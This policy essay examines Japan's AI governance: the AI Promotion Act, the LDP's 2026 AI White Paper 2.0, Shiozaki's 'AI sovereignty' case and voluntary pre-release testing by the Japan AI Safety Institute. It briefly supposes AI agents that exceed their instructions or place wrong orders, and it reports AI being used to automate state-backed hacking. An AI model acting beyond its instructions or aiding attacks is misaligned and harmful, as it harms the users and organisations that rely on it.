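In his CSIS paper, Habuka, who had spoken to the party's AI team five days after it received the draft law, gave several reasons for the retreat. The risks were complex, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and European leaders had begun to worry that their rules were stifling innovation. The LDP also lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass.

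The repeal cannot have started the change, because it came in January 2025, when the bill had been a promotion bill for at least two months. Trump's promise to repeal the order was known earlier and may have had some influence. Events in Washington badly damaged the party's original argument, which depended on Europe and the United States converging. Once they diverged, Japan could not match both, and a strict law might have left it out of step with its closest ally.

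The ruling coalition's loss of its majority is a less convincing explanation. Two opposition parties supported the Act, and the Communists, who opposed it, wanted a ban on military AI. The upper house committee asked about tougher treatment of companies that ignored advice. Perhaps a bill imposing duties on a few frontier developers could have passed, but the government never submitted one to the Diet.

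There is a serious case for the lighter law. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argued that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines even when not legally required to. They want to protect their reputations and keep government support, and they know that misbehavior may lead to stricter rules. Leading firms often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. Guidelines are also quicker to revise than statutes, and the ministries updated the AI Guidelines for Business twice within a year of publishing them. Companies may also be more open with officials who cannot fine them.

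The pressures that Yoshinaga described work best on companies with deep roots in Japan. The February draft targeted developers of frontier models, most of them foreign, and several of those pressures are weaker on foreign companies. Yoshinaga wrote that foreign companies could also face restrictions on their operations if they ignored guidelines, but she did not identify a legal power to impose such restrictions, and the Act does not provide one. She acknowledged that the approach depends on trust, and that the government might need stronger measures if trust failed. Habuka, who generally favoured the lighter approach, warned that a company that cooperates may be criticised for what it discloses, while one that refuses escapes attention.

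The study group worried about frightening Japanese companies. That was a good reason to avoid a broad law with penalties, but a weaker reason to reject the narrow law in the February draft, which would have applied to almost none of them. The Act's critics have the better argument on frontier models, because these could do the most harm and voluntary compliance is least certain for them.

Ishiba seemed to want a firmer law. According to CSIS, after Diet members complained about DeepSeek's answers on the disputed Senkaku Islands, he said the government would quickly prepare a law under which it would give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed. Article 16 allows "other necessary measures" after guidance and advice. But it does not mention orders or fines, so the stronger measures would probably have to come from other laws.

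### Shiozaki from April 2024 to May 2025

Shiozaki was still a vice-minister at the health ministry in October 2024, and the April 2024 white paper does not name him. There is no known speech, interview or Diet question by him about the interim report or the bill, although the Diet's records may well contain one.

The McCain Institute credits Shiozaki with a central role in the Act but gives no details. Kiuchi and Taira were the ministers who spoke for the policy at the government's meetings. Shiozaki could have worked on the bill during the LDP's own review, but the biography does not mention this.

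## The 2026 white paper and Shiozaki's case for AI sovereignty

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* came out in May 2026 as part of a wider package of digital policy, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. The party's AI and web3 Subcommittee produced it. Taira had become the subcommittee's chair under the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange bitbank. Shiozaki was the secretary-general. News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*, a June 2026 summary of his interview with Sankei News, credits him with a central role in compiling the recommendations.

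This is better evidence than the biographies that praise his part in the 2023 white paper, because it ties him to a specific document and to a post whose holder would normally do that job. But it does not show which ideas were his. The working group consisted of seven outside specialists, three of whom, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, had also written the 2024 draft law.

Between October 2025 and April 2026 the party held 26 meetings on AI and related subjects. The speakers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic; Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind; and the head of Palantir's Japanese subsidiary, who spoke at a session on defence. At the session on work, members heard from a labour economist and the health ministry, but not from a trade union.

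The white paper focused on agentic AI, which plans its own steps towards a goal, uses other software, checks the results and chooses what to do next without an instruction at each stage. The party expected agents to file applications, make contracts and place orders, and wanted Japan to redesign industry, government and daily life on that assumption. It called the redesign "AI transformation", or AX, and described it as three shifts in thinking.

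### From sovereign AI to AI sovereignty

The Liberal Democratic Party proposed "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should keep the power to decide independently on critical AI while still working with foreign suppliers. It dismissed the wish to make everything at home as "Made-in-Japan fundamentalism". It also thought the term "sovereign AI" too narrow, because governments often use it to mean a general-purpose model that their own companies build and own, while a country also needs chips, computing power, data, cloud services and people to run them. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, Japan would control its data and be able to replace a supplier or keep operating if supply were cut off. In other areas, it would use the best technology from any country.

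Shiozaki had held the core of this view since 2023, when he warned against staking everything on a national language model. MLex reported him saying in January 2026 that Japan was not trying to compete directly with American foundation models. He discussed the white paper with Sankei in June, and News On Japan summarised its position as a middle course between heavy reliance on foreign companies and a self-contained industry that Japan could not realistically build. No known English-language speech or article by Shiozaki since June 2025 sets out the case at length, so the details have to come from the white paper, which is a collective text.

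The 2026 white paper focused on two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" serves a single field, such as drug discovery or logistics, and draws on that field's data and working practices. The party cited an estimate that the Japanese market for it would reach about 3 trillion yen by 2030. It also wanted a domestic alternative to the foreign software that prepares company data for such systems, because a few firms were coming to dominate the market for that software. "Physical AI" controls robots and other machines. The party cited a government project to produce a shared foundation model for robotics, with a budget of 387.3 billion yen for the 2026 fiscal year. It wanted the model to support specialised professional work in the real world by 2029.

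One target is hard to reconcile with Shiozaki's January remark. The party asked the economy ministry to establish, by 2027, a foundation for agents at the level of the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of model performance. That looks like competing head-to-head. The party may have meant to build on someone else's model, but it did not explain.

### Can a dependent country stay in control?

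The white paper offers three sources of control, and each has limits.

The first is the ability to switch suppliers. The government's own AI platform, GENAI, is meant to let officials choose among models without depending on one supplier, and the party expected about 180,000 government employees to have access to it in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. This should work well for drafting and searching, where several models are good enough, but less well for tasks that need the most advanced model, which may have no equal from another supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. The party cited Mythos as a warning about cyberattacks, but a foreign company was also deciding who could use a tool that Japanese banks and power companies would want for their own defence.

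Japan could keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers, where no foreign company can take them back. But these models may be less capable than closed ones. When the Japan AI Safety Institute tested how well models could develop attack code, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026).

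Japan also has bargaining power. By the party's figures, Japanese companies hold 28 per cent of the world market for chip-making equipment, second to the United States, along with 53 per cent of silicon wafers and 78 per cent of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits. AI companies need chips, so a foreign government would hesitate to cut Japan off. But withholding these exports would take effect slowly and would be hard to target. Japan could hardly stop selling photoresist over a change to an American company's terms of service, and its own exporters would be among the first to suffer.

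The party also hoped to turn know-how from factories, hospitals and building sites into data that foreign companies lack. It acknowledged that general-purpose models might eventually replace specialised ones, so it stressed speed. But several of the fields where Japan hopes to win are the ones that use AI least. In a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, only 8.9 per cent of those in health and care said their workplace was using or testing generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The figure was 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport and 17.7 per cent in construction, compared with 46.8 per cent in information and communications.

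Japan can probably keep control of its records, its government systems and its choice among the models on sale, but nothing in the white paper guarantees it access to the most capable models. Shiozaki could fairly answer that a weaker national model would not guarantee that access either, and would cost a great deal. This is a good argument against the Hinomaru LLM, but without guaranteed access, "sovereignty" somewhat overstates the control Japan would have.

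### From what AI can do to what only humans can do

The second shift is more about responsibility than skill. The Liberal Democratic Party wanted Japan to determine which decisions people must be responsible for, even when a machine could make them. It listed supervision, decision-making and emotional understanding as work for people, and wanted people to hand most other tasks to AI.

The party acknowledged the risk to jobs, citing an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of occupations face a risk of automation and research suggesting that AI agents hurt young, inexperienced workers more than older ones. It therefore considered training for the young at least as urgent as retraining for the middle-aged. It asked for regular research on jobs, better retraining and improved matching at Hello Work, the public employment service, but attached no budget to these measures. People usually learn to supervise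 work by first doing it, so if agents take the beginners' tasks, employers will need another way to train supervisors.

The party proposed its largest sum for science, about 1 trillion yen over five years for AI agents and research systems. It also wanted 3,000 AI-driven research projects within three years, though the Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, which relayed a Kyodo report on the draft, gave this target as 3,000 experts over five years. The party planned to train 3,000 teachers in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten firms with under 100 employees used AI, and the party wanted to hold seminars for the heads of small companies in every prefecture by the end of the next fiscal year.

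### From more or less regulation to designing trust

An agent's mistakes can have wider effects than a chatbot's because an agent acts on its conclusions. The party feared harm to life, property and national security. It also saw a problem with its industrial strategy, since an application built in Japan on a foreign model inherits that model's flaws.

The party wanted legislators to keep reviewing and updating binding laws while the government continued to use guidelines, an approach it called "responsible agile governance". It rejected Japan's habit of starting work on a law only after a serious accident. The approach would rely on law, technical controls such as tests and audits, and better understanding among users.

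Two of the white paper's proposals could restore part of what the AI Promotion Act left out. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for businesses that refuse in bad faith to comply with requests under Article 16, which covers investigations, guidance and advice. It argued that in an emergency Japan must not be worse informed than the United States, Europe and China, whose authorities have broader powers. Being worse informed was also the main worry behind the 2024 draft law.

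Suppose an American company's AI agent orders drugs for Japanese hospitals and begins to place wrong orders. If the company stalls when officials ask for its records, they can currently ask again, give advice and warn the public. If the law added a penalty for not complying, they could also fine the company, but only if they could prove bad faith. A company that delayed by citing its customers' privacy or an American court order might not meet that test.

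The party also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. It credited the idea to the 2024 draft, but the draft's criteria were a model's scale and purpose, whereas the new criterion is how much society depends on a system. The new criterion could cover a modest model that helps run the power grid but not a far more capable one that isn't yet used for anything important. The party also described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, although the Act kept none of the draft's seven duties.

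The main proposals on safety would affect companies as follows:

| Proposal | What the party asked for | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for refusing Article 16 requests | The Cabinet Office should examine them | Binding, if the Diet enacts them |
| Safety reports on AI that serves as important infrastructure | The Cabinet Office should keep the need under review | Binding, if the Diet enacts them |
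| Notification and registration of AI robots | An expert panel should examine the need, along with liability and insurance | Binding, if the government adopts them |
| Explanations of training data when a service often infringes copyright | The Cabinet Office should request them now | The Act tells companies to cooperate, without a penalty |
| Security measures from the design stage | Developers and users should adopt them | Voluntary |
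| Tests of frontier models before release | The Japan AI Safety Institute should offer them | Voluntary |

The white paper moves the party back towards hard law, but cautiously, since every proposal that could bind companies is a request for a study.

The party also left open how the law should treat contracts that AI agents make. Japanese law recognises only people and legal entities, such as companies, as parties to a transaction. If a household's shopping agent buys ten air conditioners instead of one, the loss could fall on the household, the shop or the agent's developer. The party asked ministries to study how to divide responsibility, including when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

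### Testing frontier models before release

The party relied on the Japan AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates the safety of AI systems, for technical controls. On 19 December 2025, the subcommittee and the party's digital headquarters had issued an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute. They wanted developers around the world to commission it to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. They also wanted it to become better at evaluating cybersecurity, as both attackers and defenders were beginning to use AI. No source credits the proposal to Shiozaki personally.

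The party used the British institute as its benchmark for the number and quality of staff. As a first step, it wanted to increase the Japanese institute's staff from 30 to 60. Every ministry would lend staff, and those most concerned with digital policy would lend several. The institute would be free to hire experts from Japan and abroad at salaries above the civil service scale. The Cabinet Office and the economy ministry would share responsibility for the institute and provide steady funding. Until it had its own laboratories and expertise, the institute would work with other public and private bodies.

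Under this plan, developers choose whether to ask for a test. The party did not propose requiring them to wait for the result or act on it.

Leaving the choice to developers has some advantages. A willing company can explain its model and give testers deeper access than a reluctant one would. Anthropic signed a cooperation memorandum with the institute in October 2025, the same week that Amodei addressed the party, as 春夏冬 noted. It works with the American and British institutes too. Japan's approval might also help a company sell to cautious Japanese customers. The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission once it is public.

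But the companies most likely to agree are those already working with other governments, so Japan would learn least about the most worrying developers. Even a cooperative company under pressure to release might allow only two days for testing, or provide an earlier version of the model. If the test found something alarming, the institute could not make the company act on it. Voluntary testing is a sensible way to build skill, but a poor safeguard against a developer that wants to hide something. The penalties in the white paper would probably not solve this problem, because they concern requests for information and do not require developers to submit a model before release.

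### What the government took up in July 2026

The government adopted its first basic plan for AI in December 2025 and revised it half a year later. On 10 July the AI strategy headquarters approved the draft of the second plan at a ten-minute meeting. According to Cabinet Office minutes, the internal affairs minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, warned at the meeting about excessive dependence on foreign generative AI.

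The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) uses much of the party's language. The government promised to establish "open AI sovereignty", described GENAI as an example of it, and made vertical and physical AI central to its strategy. It also adopted "responsible agile governance" and the idea of combining law with technical controls and better understanding among users. It promised to hold an AI summit in Japan at an early date, while the party had asked for one in fiscal 2028.

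On safety, the government made firm commitments to expand the institute's expert staff, have the institute evaluate highly capable frontier models for threats to national security, and make sure that the results led to changes in ministries' rules. It was vague about duties, and although it promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, the plan contains no penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests and no duty to report on safety. The plan also omits the party's trillion yen for science.

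Takaichi went a little further on 10 July. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she presented the review of the Act as a way to enable the government to evaluate high-performance AI. That could mean a legal right to test models, which the party had not asked for in December. It could equally mean money and a clearer mandate for the institute.

### Cyberattacks and the move to amend the Act

By autumn, AI-assisted attacks had become the party's most pressing concern. It set up an AI and Digital Society headquarters under Takuya Hirai. At the first meeting, on 13 October, members questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic had described a Chinese state-backed operation that used its software against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In September 2026 it reported that a group apparently working for Russian intelligence had automated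 much of its hacking and targeted more than twenty organisations. Hirai thought it very likely that recent attacks had used AI. Members again sought cooperation rather than compulsion. They asked for closer links between Anthropic, the government's cybersecurity office and the Japan AI Safety Institute, 春夏冬 reported.

Taira, by then the party's cybersecurity chief, took a similar position. The business magazine Toyo Keizai stated in the headline of its November interview with him that the government could now work closely with American frontier companies if something happened. If so, the information gap that the 2024 drafters feared has narrowed, at least for companies that want to help.

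Meanwhile, a new government council on AI and digital reform met on 22 October. The review of the Act was one of its five subjects, and the council was to work out stronger AI governance after the New Year, according to 日本時事新聞. A working group of seven experts was due to meet on 28 October to discuss legal changes, including amendments to the Act. 日本時事新聞 also reported that the group is to consider how the law should deal with misuse or unexpected behaviour of powerful AI that could seriously endanger people's lives. The government expects to complete its wider package of AI and digital reforms around June 2027. It has not said whether it will propose penalties, compulsory reports or compulsory tests.

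The Communist Party, which had voted against the Act, wants much stronger measures. On 1 October its Diet members asked Takaichi to press the United States, China and other countries to halt or ban the development of the most advanced AI, its newspaper Akahata reported. The LDP instead expects foreign companies to keep improving their models and wants Japan to make the best use of them. A defender of this strategy would say that Japan cannot stop those companies anyway. The white paper's closest proposal to the Communist Party's is that Japan lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain them if they become a threat. The two parties differ less on this point than their slogans suggest, although the LDP set no point at which development should stop.

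In June 2026 Shiozaki was secretary-general of the AI and web3 Subcommittee, his last confirmed AI post. His position since the party's autumn reorganisation is unclear. No public statement by him on the recent attacks or on amending the Act has been found.
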